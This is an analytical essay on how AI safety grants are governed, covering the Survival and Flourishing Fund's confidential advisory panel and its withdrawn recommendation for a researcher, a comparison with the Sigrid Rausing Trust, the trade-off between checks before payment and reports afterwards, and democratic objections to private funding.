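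SFC wanted advice on grants whose effects people disagreed about, so it invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Nine accepted, and SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five remain anonymous.

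SFC at first gave evaluators and direct grantors the impression that the panel would vote and could veto grants. It later said that the opinions were never binding and that the mistake came from internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. SFC still used the opinions to decide which grants to refuse. It usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its own staff and the funders can see which organisation gave which opinion.

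Other organisations in the field are well placed to notice that a clumsy campaign could turn officials against everyone, but they may also compete with the applicant for money. FAR.AI, for instance, is an SFF grantee. Confidential opinions are more candid, but applicants can't correct a false claim they never hear. SFC could ask panel members to stay out of cases where they compete with the applicant, and could tell each refused applicant the main objection without saying who raised it.

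SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Few funders would object to the first standard, but the second is much harder to apply, because readers may disagree about whether a blunt advertisement about extinction is inflammatory or just honest. Applicants need examples of what it rules out before they apply, but in 2026 SFC was still settling its policy after the evaluators had started work.

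*SFF is very suboptimal* complained about these rules in the summer, and SFC's September statement conceded much of the criticism. The critic also thinks that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) succeeds in keeping its grants responsive to the funders' views. The fund answers to its two funders, who can change the result at the end of the round, while applicants had to wait for a public apology to learn what had gone wrong. Applicants also don't always know who judged them, because three of the fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 were anonymous, as were two of the twelve in 2026.

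In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, three days after announcing it. SFF called his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The round's total fell by about $1.45 million between the announcement and mid-October, but nobody has published how much of that was Wentworth's.

The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a British foundation, handled a similar problem after the 7 October 2023 attacks in Israel. Its grant agreements already banned glorifying violence and using inflammatory language. The trust's *SRT cancels grants* describes how staff reviewed all the grantees' websites and social media and found a small number that had broken the terms. Its *SRT cancelled grants* quotes some of the offending words and says the trust also withdrew three organisations' invitations to apply for more money.

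The trust's grantees had signed its rule, and outsiders could compare the rule with the quotations, even if they disagreed with the trust's decisions. SFF justified its decision by its values, so its grantees have less idea of where the limit is. SFF is entitled to choose whom it supports, but it would be fairer to put a conduct rule in the application form and finish checking public statements before announcing a grant, because a public withdrawal can harm a researcher more than a quiet refusal.

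The case also shows that reputation is a limited check on funders. SFF reacted within days to statements that could embarrass it, but it will feel no such pressure if a grantee's research turns out to be useless, because hardly anyone will notice.

### Checks before payment or reports afterwards

Accountable funders tend to check applicants thoroughly before they pay, because an official or trustee can then show that they followed the procedure. These checks can cost more than they save on small grants, but they pay off on larger ones. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000, and three recipients would misuse the money. Checking all 100 recipients at $500 each costs $50,000. If the checks catch two of the three, they save $100,000, twice what they cost.

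Reading reports afterwards might cost $100 per grant, or $10,000 in total. Even if the reports reveal all three cases, the fund will probably recover little of the money. The main benefits are that the fund won't pay those people again and that it learns which honest projects produced something useful, which it couldn't learn from any check before payment.

Funders need to check early for problems they can't undo, such as a payment that breaks sanctions law or a campaign that could harm other people's work. Most questions about research quality can wait for a report. Threatening to take money back is riskier than either kind of review, because grantees have usually spent it on salaries. The Python Software Foundation turned down $1.5 million partly because of this risk, and a small AI safety group would be even less able to repay that much. Paying in stages gives the funder similar protection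 and limits what the grantee can lose.

The members of a pool can agree on one short report for all of them. An agency that must satisfy auditors can still ask for receipts from the projects it pays for, without requiring them from other members' grantees.

### Private risk-taking and democracy

Donors who answer to nobody can support ideas that an official would find hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two arguments by the political theorist Rob Reich for letting them do so. The first, pluralism, is that many donors supporting many causes make a society more varied than a government would on its own. The second, discovery, is that foundations can run long experiments that politicians facing an election would avoid.

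AI safety fits the discovery argument well. Private donors were funding it by 2017, when few others were, and the big government programmes came years later. But wealthy donors don't automatically take useful risks. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* warns that new donors tend to choose safe, well-known groups or give their money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes.

The democratic objection is that large gifts are a form of power. Citizens are supposed to have an equal say over important public decisions, and a billionaire who pays for research, training and advocacy has much more say than others. Wang (2026) makes an angrier version of this complaint in a Stanford student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. He accuses a network of philanthropies, nonprofits and political committees of a planned effort to win public support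 for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development.

Planning a campaign and trying to persuade the public are normal in politics, and AI companies do both. The complaint is stronger when many groups that look separate depend on the same few donors, as they often do in AI safety, because officials may mistake the views of those donors for independent agreement among many groups. Advocacy groups could answer much of the criticism by naming their main funders whenever they publish a poll or write to a legislator.

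Government control isn't an easy solution, as NSF's recent history shows. Voters can reasonably decide through their representatives how much to spend on AI safety and what the law should require, but those representatives are badly placed to judge whether a particular proposal for understanding a neural network will work. When political appointees can overrule reviewers on individual grants, researchers have reason to avoid subjects that might annoy the appointees. Private money can keep work on those subjects going, including research that criticises the government.

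Some philosophers worry more about the people who depend on donors. A researcher whose livelihood depends on one funder has to please that funder. The encyclopedia describes a proposed remedy of having enough competing philanthropists that people can choose among them. That is another reason for foundations that share application files and due diligence to keep making their funding decisions separately.

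The democratic objection is weakest for research that anyone can check, such as a published test of whether a model deceives its users. Even if a private donor pays for the test, others can repeat it, reject the results or draw a different political conclusion. The objection is much stronger for campaigns to change the law. A shared fund could reasonably pay for research and leave advocacy to donors who support it separately, under their own names. Governments and cautious foundations would also find it easier to join, because they wouldn't have to defend campaigns they never chose.
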